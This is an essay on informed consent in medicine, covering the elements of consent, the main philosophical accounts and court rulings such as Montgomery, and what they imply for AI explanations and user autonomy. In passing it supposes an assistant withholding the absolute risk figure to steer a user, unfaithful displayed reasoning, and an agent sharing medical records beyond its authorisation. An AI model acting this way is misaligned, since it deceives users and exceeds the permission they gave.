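# Informed consent in medicine and what it shows about AI explanations and user autonomy

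## What informed consent is and what counts as an AI explanation

Informed consent is voluntary permission for an intervention, given by a person who has the capacity to decide and understands what matters about the intervention. Because of it, a capable adult may refuse an operation that every doctor involved recommends. The term first appeared in 1957, and serious discussion began only around 1972, according to the historical entry *Informed Consent* on Encyclopedia.com. Older medical ethics favored withholding information. An ancient Hippocratic text, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, advised physicians to "conceal most things from the patient".

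AI assistants are chat programs built on large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text to produce their own. People ask them about drugs, contracts and money, often because they cannot work out the answer themselves, and the reply usually comes with an explanation. The user is in a position a little like a patient's, having to make a decision and live with the result while relying on a source that appears to know more. Medicine has decades of experience with giving people information in the hope that it will leave them in charge of their own decisions.

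### A drug that lowers a risk from 10% to 7.5%

The following invented case applies to both medicine and AI, and its numbers are round to keep the arithmetic easy. A 58-year-old woman asks an AI assistant whether she should start taking a daily tablet. The tablet would lower her chance of a heart attack over the next ten years from 10% to 7.5%, but it gives some people muscle pain.

There are three common ways to state the benefit:

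- The relative risk reduction is the share of the original risk that the drug removes: (10 − 7.5) ÷ 10 = 25%.
- The absolute risk reduction is the plain difference: 10% − 7.5% = 2.5 percentage points.
- The number needed to treat is how many people must take the drug for ten years for one of them to avoid an attack: 100 ÷ 2.5 = 40.

Of those 40 people, four would have a heart attack without the drug and three would have one with it. The other 36 would still take the tablet for ten years, though they would not have an attack either way.

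All three figures are correct, but they give different information. A drug that cut a risk from 2% to 1.5% would also give a relative reduction of 25%, but 200 people would have to take it for one to benefit. None of the figures determines what the woman should do. She may think one chance in 40 is well worth a daily tablet if her father died of a heart attack at 60, but she may decide against it if she dislikes medicines and already has sore joints.

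### The elements of consent

Writers on medical ethics usually divide informed consent into five elements: capacity (also called competence), disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, and the act of consent (also called authorisation). Any one of these can be missing even when the other four are present.

A man in an acute manic phase may lack the capacity to consent. He may hear all about the tablet, repeat the figures correctly and agree to it freely, and still be unable to weigh the figures against anything else in his life. A month later he may be able to. Disclosure fails when the doctor leaves out the muscle pain and the patient, who understands everything she is told, agrees without knowing about it. Comprehension often fails in drug trials, where some volunteers believe they are sure to get the treatment even after researchers explain in plain language that some participants will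 get a placebo. This is part of what bioethicists call the therapeutic misconception. Voluntariness fails when a well-informed man gives a kidney only because his family forces him to.

Failures of authorisation are harder to spot. The bioethicist Ruth Faden and the philosopher Tom Beauchamp, who wrote the standard analysis of informed consent, describe a patient who goes along with a treatment plan much as a child submits to punishment from a school principal (*The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, 1986). He may know exactly what is coming, but it does not occur to him that the doctor needs his permission, so he never gives it.

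Disclosure, one of the five elements, is not always necessary for informed consent. A cardiologist who needs the tablet herself can give well-informed consent without being told anything, because she already knows the relevant facts. Faden and Beauchamp conclude that disclosure is not part of the meaning of informed consent. It matters because it is how most patients usually come to understand what they are consenting to.

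Doctors have often understood informed consent differently. Beauchamp and Faden (1995), in *Informed Consent*, cite a 1982 survey that asked American physicians what the term meant to them. Only 26% mentioned the patient giving permission, consenting or agreeing to treatment, and in a related question only 9% mentioned the patient making a choice or stating a preference. Most seem to have equated informed consent with the doctor's explanation. In 1976, the US Supreme Court had similarly accepted that the term meant giving information about what would be done and its consequences.

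No doctor can disclose everything, so Beauchamp and Faden limit the duty to disclose to material information, meaning what a reasonable patient needs to choose among the alternatives. Some courts have instead asked what responsible doctors would disclose. The 1995 entry also expands the list of elements to seven, and one of the additions is a recommendation. That fits the heart-drug case, where the woman asked whether she should take the tablet.

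### Two senses of informed consent

The most useful idea in the 1986 analysis is that people use one phrase for two different things.

In one sense, informed consent is an autonomous authorisation. A patient gives it when she intentionally authorises a professional to do something, with substantial understanding and substantial freedom from control by others. Faden and Beauchamp require only substantial understanding because they reject the view that real consent demands perfect understanding and is therefore impossible. In the other sense, informed consent is whatever satisfies an institution's rules, which may call for a signature, a witness, a minimum age or a day's wait. If the patient and the staff meet these rules, the consent is effective even if the patient did not understand or freely choose what she agreed to.

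Autonomous authorisation and legally effective consent can each occur without the other. Faden and Beauchamp imagine nineteen-year-old identical twins, Carol and Martie. Martie, who has only one kidney, is badly hurt in a car accident and urgently needs a transplant. Carol has expected this for years, and she agrees to donate after talking it over with the transplant team and with friends. But nobody under 21 can consent to surgery in their state, and her parents, who were in Nepal at the time, sue the hospital. Carol gave an autonomous authorisation that had no legal effect.

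A North Carolina statute in force when Faden and Beauchamp wrote provides an example of the reverse case. Under it, a signed form was valid consent if a reasonable person would have understood the disclosure, even if the actual patient had not. Even when the doctor had told the patient nothing, the consent was still valid as long as a reasonable person would have agreed if informed.

Hospitals need consent rules that staff can follow and inspectors can check, and courts need them because they cannot look into a patient's mind years later. But the rules exist to help people decide for themselves, so Faden and Beauchamp judge them by that aim. Other things being equal, one set of rules is better than another if it leads to more autonomous authorisations, turns away fewer people like Carol, and accepts fewer signatures from people who did not understand what they signed. Faden and Beauchamp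 do not say how well a set of rules must do to be acceptable. They accept that cost, fairness to staff and the welfare of patients can justify looser rules, but they place the burden of proof on whoever defends those rules.

The same standard applies to software. If users must tick a box to confirm that they understand the limits of an AI assistant, everyone who goes on to use it will have ticked the box, whether or not they understand those limits. Finding out how many do would require measuring their understanding separately.

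### What autonomy means here

Philosophers have many rival accounts of autonomy. In this report, a person acts autonomously when she decides by her own values, with an accurate enough understanding of the situation, and free of control by others. This working definition combines Faden and Beauchamp's conditions with the general idea in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) that autonomy means living by reasons and motives that are one's own and not the product of manipulative or distorting outside forces.

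A person can decide by her own values without deciding well. The woman may turn the tablet down for a reason that her doctor thinks is poor, and the decision is still hers. She may also let someone else decide. Faden and Beauchamp allow that a patient can autonomously authorise a physician to make all the medical decisions. A user who tells an assistant to pick for her could be doing something similar, provided she knows what decision she is handing over and what she is handing it to.

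To have a true enough picture, the patient needs a rough sense of how large the benefit is, what the drug might do to her and what else she could try, but she doesn't need to know pharmacology. Suppose she reads "cuts your risk by 25%" and takes it to mean that the drug spares 25 of every 100 people a heart attack. The real figure is 2.5, so she overestimates the benefit tenfold even though what she read was accurate.

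Freedom from control is the hardest condition to define. Philosophers broadly agree that extremes such as brainwashing and addiction threaten autonomy, but they do not agree on what separates an influence that undermines autonomy from one that simply gives a person a motive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* calls the distinction extremely elusive. An assistant that mentions the 25% and leaves out the 2.5 points is far from brainwashing anyone, but the omission is not obviously harmless.

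### What AI assistants offer as explanation

Authorisation, one element of consent, has no close counterpart when an assistant only gives advice. The woman does not authorise the assistant to do anything to her. If she starts the tablet, she authorises a doctor to prescribe it. Faden and Beauchamp confined the term "informed consent" to medicine and research, and resisted extending it to bank withdrawals or appliance repairs. Authorisation does apply when an assistant acts for its user, for example by ordering the tablets. For advice alone, what carries over from medicine is the concern with understanding and control.

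An AI explanation is anything an AI system says or shows to account for its answer. Several quite different things fit that description.

| What the assistant shows | In the heart-drug case | What it is about |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the answer | "The tablet would lower your ten-year risk from 10% to 7.5%." | Whether the advice is right |
| Displayed reasoning | A panel of text that weighs her age and risk before the answer appears | How the system reached the advice, or so it seems |
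| Sources | A link to a trial or a treatment guideline | Whether the advice is right, if she opens the link |
| Stated confidence | "I am fairly sure of this." | How likely the advice is to be right |
| Labels and disclaimers | "AI can make mistakes. Talk to your doctor." | The system in general |

Explaining why an answer is right is different from explaining why the system gave it. Research on medical AI began with the second kind of explanation. *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Amann, Blasimme and colleagues, 2020) defines explainability as a characteristic that lets a person reconstruct why a system produced its prediction. It illustrates the need for this with a model that researchers at Mount Sinai hospital built to identify high-risk patients from X-ray images. The model did very well there, but its performance dropped sharply at other hospitals because it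 had learned to recognise the particular X-ray machine that Mount Sinai used for its intensive-care patients. A doctor could have looked at one of those images and correctly explained why the patient was at high risk, but that explanation would have had nothing to do with how the model got its answer.

Most explanations that come with chat answers support the answer rather than describe how the model reached it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) use "explanation" to mean the supporting details in a response, which they note describe why the answer is correct, not necessarily why the model gave it. They count sources as a separate feature but grant that sources could be called part of the explanation.

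Both kinds of explanation matter to the woman. Reasons and sources let her check the advice, for example by taking the figures to a pharmacist or reading the trial. An account of how the system reached its advice matters most when she cannot check it. If the assistant recommended the tablet mainly because she wrote "I suppose I should finally start", she would want to know that, even if the published evidence for the drug were good. Patients have the same interest in their doctors' motives, because a fee can influence even a medically sound recommendation.

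*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes three qualities of explanations that people tend to confuse. A plausible explanation seems coherent to a person. A useful one helps the person with a task, such as judging whether the answer is correct. A faithful one names the factors that actually produced the answer. A fluent paragraph can be very plausible without being useful or faithful.

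Displayed reasoning invites the most confusion, because it looks like a record of how the system reached its answer. Many current models generate a long intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, observe that people often read these traces as the origin of the answer, despite evidence that they need not reflect the computation. They distinguish traces from summaries of traces and from justifications that a model writes after the fact. They also test a rarer type of explanation, which gives arguments for and against the answer.

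In practice, users of the leading commercial assistants do not see the reasoning trace. According to Anthropic's developer guide, *Thinking*, the visible text is a summary that a different model writes, and no setting returns the raw version. Current models such as Claude Fable 5.2 return no reasoning text by default. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide from the period of GPT-5.5, describes a similar arrangement, in which developers can request a summary but the raw reasoning stays hidden. In the guide's example, the question is the capital of France, and the model answers with one sentence naming Paris. The summary describes the model considering whether to add a hint of the city's charm, but its only account of how the model knows the answer is that it is a well-known fact.

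Labels and disclaimers most resemble the hospital consent form. Some are liability cover, meaning disclosures that mainly protect the provider from blame. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of people who use language models for mental health support, found that users and clinicians wanted something closer to informed consent, with the system's limits explained before the user becomes deeply involved. One clinician said such disclosure "protects the person who created it and the person using it". Another compared it with telling every patient that therapists are mandated reporters, who must by law report certain things they hear. A patient can act on that warning by choosing what to say. "AI can make mistakes" helps the 58-year-old much less, because the same line appears under good advice and bad.

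## Philosophical arguments about what disclosure is for

The Stanford entry *Informed Consent* asks why medicine gives a patient a veto over her doctors. Plato thought that a sick man should go to a physician, just as citizens should turn to whoever is able to govern. Defenders of democracy can reply that many voters together may judge better than one expert, but a patient is only one person and usually not an expert. Philosophers have defended her veto as a way to govern her own life, as a protection against deception and coercion, and as a way to get treatment that fits her values, and each defense calls for a different kind of explanation.

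### Self-determination

Jay Katz, a psychoanalyst who taught at Yale Law School, argued for patients' self-determination in *The Silent World of Doctor and Patient* (1984). He wrote that medicine had always relied on one-way trust and that doctors encouraged patients to give up their autonomy. He wanted doctors and patients to talk decisions through. He was especially concerned with uncertainty and, according to Metapsychology's review of the book, thought that doctors who stay silent about the limits of medical knowledge abandon their patients. The courts' response did not impress him, and in an encyclopedia entry, *Informed Consent*, he called the legal doctrine the "groping efforts" of judges.

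Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979) made respect for autonomy one of the four standard principles of medical ethics, along with doing good, avoiding harm and justice. In their view, respecting autonomy requires professionals to give patients information and help them understand it, in addition to not interfering with their choices.

This account sets a high standard for explanations. The woman considering the heart tablet would need to understand the size of the benefit and the risk of muscle pain. If the trials had included few women of her age, Katz would want the assistant to tell her so. She should also be able to object and ask questions. An accurate answer would not be enough if she misunderstood it. But surveys repeatedly show that patients understand far less than this, so a strict version of the account would invalidate much of the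 consent that hospitals rely on.

### Protection against deception and coercion

The British philosopher Onora O'Neill thinks autonomy is the wrong foundation for informed consent. In *Some Limits of Informed Consent* (2003), she points out that philosophers mean many different things by "autonomy", and that not all of them matter much ethically. She thinks a better reason for consent procedures is that they assure patients that nobody is deceiving or coercing them.

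O'Neill argues that people consent to an act under some description, and that their consent does not automatically extend to other true descriptions of the same act. A man may agree to "a routine blood test" without agreeing to a test for HIV, even if the routine test includes one. A longer consent form can add descriptions but will always leave some out. She concludes that completely specific consent is an illusion. She would let patients control how much information they receive and withdraw consent they have already given.

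Neil Manson and O'Neill developed this view in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007). They treat consent as a waiver. Cutting someone open is normally a serious wrong, and a patient who consents to surgery waives the prohibition against it for one surgeon and one purpose. All the surgeon's other obligations stay in force. Manson and O'Neill also reject the picture of information as a substance that doctors transfer to patients. Telling somebody something is an act, and it can go wrong if the speaker is untruthful or irrelevant, uses words the listener cannot follow, or makes claims the listener cannot assess.

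On this account the woman does not need full comprehension. If she asks only for the main point, she loses nothing as long as it is honest and she can ask for more. An assistant that gave her the 25% figure but withheld the 2.5-point figure to get her to take the tablet would fail this test, even though the 25% figure is true. A company might also fail it by presenting a panel of displayed reasoning as the record of how its system reached an answer when it was not. But a person can be badly mistaken without anyone misleading her. If the woman reads both figures and still believes that the tablet saves 25 people in 100, O'Neill's account gives less reason to object than Katz's does.

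### A better fit with the person's values

Whether the tablet is worth taking depends partly on what the woman cares about, which her doctor may not know. In *Four Models of the Physician-Patient Relationship* (1992), the physicians Ezekiel and Linda Emanuel described an "interpretive" model, in which the doctor helps the patient work out her values and which treatment would serve them. They contrasted this with an "informative" model, in which the doctor supplies facts to a patient who already knows what she wants.

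The ethicist Robert Veatch doubted that consent could ensure that a treatment suits the patient. In *Abandoning Informed Consent* (1995), he argued that doctors cannot reliably guess what is best for a patient, and that their own values influence which options they mention. He suggested that patients should choose doctors who share their deepest values.

An explanation meant to help a person make a choice that fits their values has to connect the facts to what they care about, so an assistant would often need to ask them something before answering. On this view, comprehension matters only as a means to that fit. Suppose a system could predict very accurately from the woman's past choices that she would want the tablet. It could tell her to take it without explaining anything, and her treatment would fit her values perfectly. Katz would still object, because the woman would not have decided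 anything.

### The case against mandated disclosure

All of these accounts give disclosure some useful work to do. Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010), in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, argue that it rarely does that work when the law requires it. They are law professors, and they are writing about rules that make one party give another a standard package of information. Examples include loan terms, consent forms, contract terms and the warnings that American police read to suspects. They accept that information sometimes helps people. Their claim is that mandated disclosure depends on a long series of conditions, and that lawmakers, providers and readers seldom meet them all:

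1. Lawmakers must pick the right information and stop there. In practice each new scandal leads them to add more.
2. People must want to make the decision. In one study, patients' desire for information averaged 80 on a scale from 0 to 100, but their desire to make their own medical decisions averaged only 33.
3. People must notice the information and take it in. Under 1% of patients in one survey knew how their hospital or surgeon had scored in published ratings.
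4. People must understand it. Simpler wording helps less than reformers hope, because technical terms pack complex ideas into few words, and a form without them gets longer.
5. People must be able to use it. A patient may have to choose between a treatment that is safe but often fails and one that usually works but sometimes kills. She knows that she wants to live and to avoid side effects, and this does not settle the matter. She must also predict how she will feel about living with the result, which people do badly. Experts rely on patterns they have learned from many earlier cases, and no form can pass those on.
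6. People must have time to do all this for every disclosure they meet.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider think the last condition would defeat the method even if people could meet the others. They illustrate it with an invented man, Chris Consumer, who reads everything, including the warnings on his vitamins and toaster, 3,350 words of terms on a sports page and a 2,023-word privacy notice at the pharmacy. In the evening he falls asleep over his mortgage papers. When he gets a flu shot, he reads two pages of risks, but as far as he can tell they leave out the one thing that worries him, a rumor that one version of the vaccine is unsafe.

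They also describe the drawbacks of required disclosure. Johns Hopkins Hospital spent $114,528 setting up a program to comply with a law on telling patients about advance directives, which are instructions for care if they later become unable to decide. Required forms also take up time that staff could use to teach patients how to take their medicine, even though patients follow their treatment only about half the time. Disclosure can also weaken other protections. Courts sometimes strike down a harsh contract term because the company hid it, and they have less reason to do so if the customer signed a form that mentioned it.

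The two suggest that people mostly want advice rather than data. They add that the adviser must truly be expert and serve the client, and that neither is easy to guarantee. Most of their argument applies to the warning "AI can make mistakes", because it is a standard disclosure that nobody requested. An explanation that answers the woman's own question is much closer to advice, because she wanted it, it concerns a decision she is making, and she can also ask about the flu shot rumor. It is still unclear whether the assistant is expert enough and whose interests it serves.

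### Replies to the case against disclosure

Ben-Shahar and Schneider hardened their position in their book *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), writing that "If disclosure could work, it would be working now." In *TMI?* (2015), a review of the book, Bubb accepts most of their diagnosis but rejects their proposal to bar most new mandates. Some mandates work. When Los Angeles made restaurants display hygiene grades, food-borne illness fell by 20%. Similar schemes in San Diego and New York brought no health benefit, which Bubb blames on the inspections. Nearly every restaurant in San Diego got an A, and a New York restaurant's score one year poorly predicted its score the next. Before nutrition labels became compulsory in the United States, makers of salad dressing usually labeled only their low-fat products. Once every bottle had a label, sales of the fattiest dressings fell significantly.

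A hygiene grade or a fat content label gives shoppers a single fact about something they already care about. Ben-Shahar and Schneider themselves accept that such simple information can work. The success of these disclosures is therefore weak evidence that a 20-page consent form would work, and better evidence for a short, prominent statement such as "one person in 40 benefits".

Disclosure may also change what providers do, even if hardly anybody reads it. Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman (2014), in *Disclosure*, call this the telltale heart effect, after the Poe story in which a murderer confesses because he imagines that the police can hear his victim's heartbeat. They cite a study of fast-food menus from 2005 to 2011. Most research finds that calorie labels have little or no effect on what customers choose, but chains with restaurants in places that required the labels added more healthy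 main dishes than other chains did. But the change in average calories per main dish was no different between the two groups. Loewenstein and his coauthors suspect that sellers overestimate how many people are looking, and wonder whether the effect will last once sellers learn otherwise.

Providers can also respond badly. *Disclosure* describes an experiment in which people imagined advising someone who had to estimate the number of jelly beans in a jar. The adviser would earn $50 if the estimate was too high. Participants thought it less unethical to exaggerate when the other person knew about the $50. In related experiments, disclosing the conflict of interest left advisers better off and the people they advised worse off. But in three experiments by Sah and Loewenstein, advisers could avoid the conflict, and having to disclose it deterred them from accepting it. A rule requiring AI companies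 to disclose paid recommendations might therefore lead some of them to refuse the payments, but companies that accepted the money might feel freer to push the products.

Another defense of disclosure relies on a small number of careful readers. If a seller cannot tell who reads the terms, and enough readers walk away from bad ones, it has to offer decent terms to everyone. Economists call this the informed-minority hypothesis. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tested it by tracking 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in every 1,000 opened the license agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it.

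Ben-Shahar and Schneider add that companies can reward only the customers who read the terms. The cable company Comcast let customers keep their right to sue if they opted out of arbitration within 30 days, which helped only those who found the clause. The hypothesis also doesn't suit medicine, where patients use the same information differently and one patient's careful reading does little to help the next. It may fit AI assistants better, because millions of people use the same model. If a few researchers show that the model's explanations are often false, the finding is relevant to all those users, but it helps them only if the company acts on it or they can switch to a better assistant.

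In *Mistaking the Symptom for the Disease* (The Regulatory Review, 2015), the law professor Lauren Willis argues that Ben-Shahar and Schneider blame the wrong thing, because people dislike burdensome decisions whether or not a disclosure comes with them. Nobody wants to choose among 30 prescription drug plans without knowing what illnesses lie ahead. Willis calls disclosure a fig leaf for not regulating, and wants the law to stop companies from using it to escape responsibility for unsafe products and unfair terms. By the same reasoning, a company whose assistant gave out dangerous drug doses should have to fix the assistant even if it carried a warning label. Ben-Shahar and Schneider agree that a disclosure alone should have no legal consequences.

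A disclosure may change behavior without informing anyone. Bubb describes a study of calorie labels at Starbucks in which the average calories per purchase fell by 6%. Customers' knowledge of calorie counts did not improve measurably, but more of them mentioned calories, health or nutrition as a reason for their choice. The labels seem to have worked mainly by drawing attention to calories. O'Neill would have little to object to, because the numbers were true and customers were free to ignore them. But the drop in calories is very weak evidence that customers understood the information.

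### Whether people are owed an explanation from medical AI

Some medical AI systems, which critics call black boxes, are so complex that nobody can follow how they reach a result. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviews 34 publications on whether doctors should insist on systems that humans can understand. It finds no consensus and no trend over time.

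The philosopher Alex John London, the leading skeptic, points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that doctors often do not know how their treatments work. Other writers in the review cite acetaminophen, the diabetes drug metformin, many antidepressants and gastric bypass surgery, whose mechanisms remain partly or wholly unclear. Patients consent to these treatments because they can learn the benefits, risks and alternatives, and careful testing can supply the same facts about a black box. Requiring an explanation of the mechanism only for AI would therefore be a double standard. If the understandable system is less accurate, this requirement would also leave some patients with a wrong diagnosis that the black box would have avoided.

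One objection is that test results from one place may not hold in another. An AI system for detecting diabetic eye disease had outperformed expert ophthalmologists during its development, but poor lighting at a hospital in Thailand left it unable to grade many images. Blackman and Veerapen answer that the problem lay in how developers built and tested the system. They seem right, because a doctor in Thailand would have learned more from the conditions of the original tests than from a colored map of the parts of an image the system had relied on.

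Other critics say that a doctor who prescribes lithium at least knows her own reasons for prescribing it. She might decide against it for a patient whose age or ethnic group was barely represented in the trials. Blackman and Veerapen reply that she can also compare the patient with an AI system's training data. She can do this only if the developer publishes a description of the data.

The comparison with drugs fits chat assistants less well because an assistant gives advice and a drug does not. The woman with the heart tablet is judging an adviser as well as a treatment, so the adviser's motives matter too. Testing also differs. A drug trial measures what one drug does for one condition, whereas an assistant writes a new answer for each user. A high average score on medical questions shows how often such answers are right, but she can't tell from it whether hers is.

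The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defends a right to explanation on different grounds. *The Right to Explanation* (2022) is about institutions that make decisions about people, such as employers, lenders and public agencies. Vredenburgh argues that people need to be able to stand up for their interests when dealing with these institutions, which she calls informed self-advocacy. Explanations help them see what they could change to get a better result next time, spot a mistake or an unfair rule, and hold someone responsible.

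Suppose an insurer's AI system refuses to pay for the woman's tablets. If she learns that the reason was a missing cholesterol test, she can take the test or prove that she already had one. Being told that the system is 95% accurate, or how its mathematics works, would not help her. Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm make a similar proposal for diagnosis in *The Four Dimensions of Contestable AI Diagnostics* (2020). They argue that to contest a diagnosis, patients need to know what data the system used, what biases it may have, how well it performs, and how doctors and the system divided the work, none of which requires an account of the system's mechanism.

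The two sides disagree less than it first appears. London's argument is strongest where someone has tested the system well and the patient can refuse its recommendations, and Vredenburgh's where an institution has already decided and the person must live with the decision or contest it.

A related dispute is whether doctors must tell patients that they used AI at all. Hatherley devotes a chapter of a doctoral thesis, *Data over dialogue* (2023), to the question, and answers no in a later article, *Are Clinicians Ethically Obligated to Disclose Their Use of Medical Machine Learning Systems to Patients?* (2024). There Hatherley rejects four arguments for such a duty, based on risk, patients' rights, material information and autonomy. Hatherley also warns that mandatory disclosure could let hospitals and developers avoid blame when someone misuses a system, which is very close to Willis's complaint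 about fine print. The argument from material information looks hardest to dismiss, because a patient who would have asked for a second opinion had she known about the AI has lost a choice that mattered to her.

### How AI advice differs from consent to surgery

An assistant that only gives advice does nothing to the user's body, so it needs no waiver in Manson and O'Neill's sense, which considerably weakens the comparison with medicine. Coercion is also less of a worry, since the woman can close the window, but deception is still as much of a worry because she may act on a false answer as readily as on a true one.

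People rarely have surgery, but they may consult an AI assistant many times a day. If a user asked ten questions daily and each answer came with a 200-word disclosure, she would have 730,000 words of disclosure to read each year, more than an ordinary consumer could keep up with. A consent procedure for every answer is therefore unworkable, and explanations have to be short or available on request.

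Doctors also owe their patients loyalty. Hatherley quotes a definition of the doctor-patient relationship as fiduciary, meaning that the doctor must act in the patient's interest. The definition includes duties to keep confidences, explain the options and not abandon the patient. These duties protect even patients who understand very little. The company behind an AI assistant has generally made no such promises, and it may earn more if people use the product more. Users of AI therefore depend more on disclosure than patients do, because they have fewer other protections.

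Disclosure may not be enough to protect autonomy. In *Knowledge Isn't Power*, Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) apply informed consent to social robots, which use faces, gestures and speech to draw social responses from people. They argue that a well-informed person may still be unable to resist, much as viewers grow attached to film characters they know to be fictional. They also cite Replika, a companion chatbot that lost its erotic features in 2023. Users were so distressed that the company posted information about suicide prevention. Berzuk and colleagues think that physical robots affect people more strongly than characters on a screen, so their argument applies only partly to ordinary chat, although Replika's users were reacting to software without a physical body.

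The comparison with consent becomes much closer when an AI system acts for its user. Such systems, called agents, can place orders, send messages and move money. Suppose the woman tells an agent to "sort out my prescription", and it sends her full medical history to an online pharmacy. She authorized an order, but whether she also authorized sharing her records is the kind of question O'Neill raises about descriptions. The pharmacy will have the records whatever the answer. Like a surgeon, the agent needs permission for a particular purpose and can take actions that nobody can reverse.

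An agent may take hundreds of steps, though, and if it asked the user to approve each one, she would soon click yes out of habit. It makes more sense for her to set limits at the start and be able to stop the agent at any time, and for the agent to ask again before it spends money or shares private data. This resembles O'Neill's advice on consent forms, which was to let people choose how much they hear and let them change their minds.

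### Four questions about any explanation

The philosophers disagree about how much an explanation must achieve, but their arguments point to four things that evidence can check.

- Is it material? The information should be likely to matter to the person's decision. British courts have applied a version of this test to doctors since the *Montgomery* judgment of 2015. For the woman with the tablet, the 2.5 points and the muscle pain are material, and the chemistry of the drug probably is not.
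- Does the person understand it? Katz's account needs a firmer yes than O'Neill's does, but no account is satisfied if she overestimates the benefit tenfold and decides on that basis.
- Is it true of the system? Reasons for taking the tablet have to be true of the tablet. If the assistant also claims to show how it reached its advice, that account has to be faithful and not merely plausible.
- Does it leave the person able to refuse? She should be able to turn down the advice, look at the alternatives or halt an agent, without the explanation having pressured her or hidden a way out.

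## Court decisions on what patients must be told

Whether a fact is material depends on who judges it, and English courts long left that judgment to doctors. *Core information sets for informed consent to surgical interventions* recounts *Bolam* (1957), in which a patient sued after he broke bones during electroconvulsive therapy. The judge told the jury that doctors were not negligent if they had followed a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepted as proper, even if other doctors did things differently. Lawyers call this the *Bolam* test, or the professional standard when it is applied to disclosure. Under this standard, a patient who sued over an undisclosed risk would normally lose if respectable doctors testified that they would not have disclosed it either.

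American judges broke with this rule in 1972, when a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held in *Canterbury v. Spence* that it was "the prerogative of the patient, not the physician" to judge where the patient's interests lay. Under the patient standard that followed, a jury considers what a reasonable person in the patient's position would expect to be told before deciding on treatment. California's supreme court also reached this view in 1972, and courts in Canada, Australia, Ireland and other countries later followed (Studdert, Mello and colleagues, 2007, *Geographic Variation in Informed Consent Law*).

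In *Sidaway* (1985), a woman injured by spinal surgery sued because her surgeon had not properly informed her of the risks. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected her claim, but the judges disagreed about what patients must be told. Lord Diplock thought that mentioning risks could only put patients off treatment that was good for them. He added that a judge, as a "highly educated man of experience", would naturally want to hear about the risks, and could ask. Lord Scarman started from the patient's right to decide and favored the patient standard. Lord Bridge wanted medical evidence to settle most cases, but would let a judge step in where a warning was obviously necessary, such as for a 10% risk of a stroke.

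In *Rogers v Whitaker* (1992), the High Court of Australia found a flaw in this reasoning. British judges had accepted that doctors must answer direct questions about risks. But if medical opinion determines which risks a doctor should disclose, a patient's question should make no difference, because it does not change medical opinion. The patient in *Rogers* was already blind in one eye, and nobody had told her that surgery might blind her in the other. The court adopted the patient standard and extended it to risks that the doctor should have known would matter to that patient.

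### The Montgomery case

Nadine Montgomery gave birth in a Scottish hospital in 1999. She was just over five feet tall and had diabetes, which makes large babies with broad shoulders more likely. Diabetic mothers had a 9–10% risk of shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's head emerges but the shoulders are too wide to follow. Her obstetrician, Dina McLellan, accepted that this risk was high but did not tell Montgomery about it. McLellan later explained that the risk of grave harm to the baby was very small, and that if she raised the subject "then everyone would ask for a caesarean section", which she did not think was in mothers' interests.

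The leading British case on disclosure is now the UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), in which a mother claimed damages for injuries her son suffered at birth. His shoulder got stuck, and it took 12 minutes to deliver him after his head appeared. The lack of oxygen caused cerebral palsy. He would have been unharmed if he had been delivered by planned caesarean.

The Scottish courts had ruled against Montgomery for two main reasons. Medical experts called by the health board said that McLellan's silence was acceptable practice. And although Montgomery had said more than once that she was worried about the baby's size, the judges held that only a question about specific risks would have obliged McLellan to explain them. The Supreme Court thought this requirement was backwards, because the patients who most need information often know too little to ask for it.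 Montgomery had a degree in molecular biology, and her mother and sister were both doctors, yet even she had not asked about specific risks.

The courts also disagreed about which risk mattered. The Scottish judges focused on grave injury to the baby. When shoulder dystocia occurs in a diabetic mother, the chance of nerve damage to the baby's arm is about 1 in 500, and the chance of cerebral palsy or death from lack of oxygen is below 1 in 1,000. The Supreme Court focused on the 9–10% chance of shoulder dystocia itself, an emergency in which doctors may have to push the baby's head back up for emergency surgery or cut through the joint at the front of the mother's pelvis to free the baby. Afterwards, 11% of mothers have a hemorrhage. A woman thinking about the delivery could therefore reasonably consider the risk large, even if a doctor who counted only badly injured babies honestly called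 it tiny.

The Supreme Court accepted that it takes medical skill to work out the risks of a treatment. Whether the patient should be told about them is a separate question, because she is entitled to decide which risks to run, and her reasons may not be medical. Two doctors who disclose different amounts may agree about the science and differ only in how much they respect their patients' right to choose. In a separate judgment, Lady Hale said that McLellan's view of caesareans looked less like a medical opinion than a belief that vaginal birth was morally preferable.

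Under *Montgomery*, doctors must take reasonable care to ensure that patients know about the material risks of a recommended treatment and about any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if it meets either of two conditions:

- A reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to find it significant.
- The doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would be likely to find it significant.

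Mulheron (2026), in *Ten years on*, reviewed about 100 cases to see how judges have applied this test. A patient's job can make a risk material. For example, a speech therapist should have been told that removing a wisdom tooth could damage nerves and impair her speech. It also matters whether another treatment avoids the risk. One surgeon repaired a woman's hernia with mesh, which could make a later pregnancy dangerous, without discussing a repair with stitches. Stitches were more likely to fail but did not carry that danger. The later cases are consistent with the Supreme Court's statement that materiality cannot be reduced to percentages. Judges found a 0.1% risk of paralysis material in one case, but not a 0.1% risk of permanent neurological damage to a baby in another.

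The duty to tell patients about risks has three exceptions. Doctors need not discuss risks with a patient who makes clear that she does not want to hear about them, and they can treat an unconscious patient in an emergency. They may also withhold information that would seriously harm the patient's health. The court warned doctors not to use the third exception to stop a patient from making a choice the doctor disagrees with, as McLellan had done.

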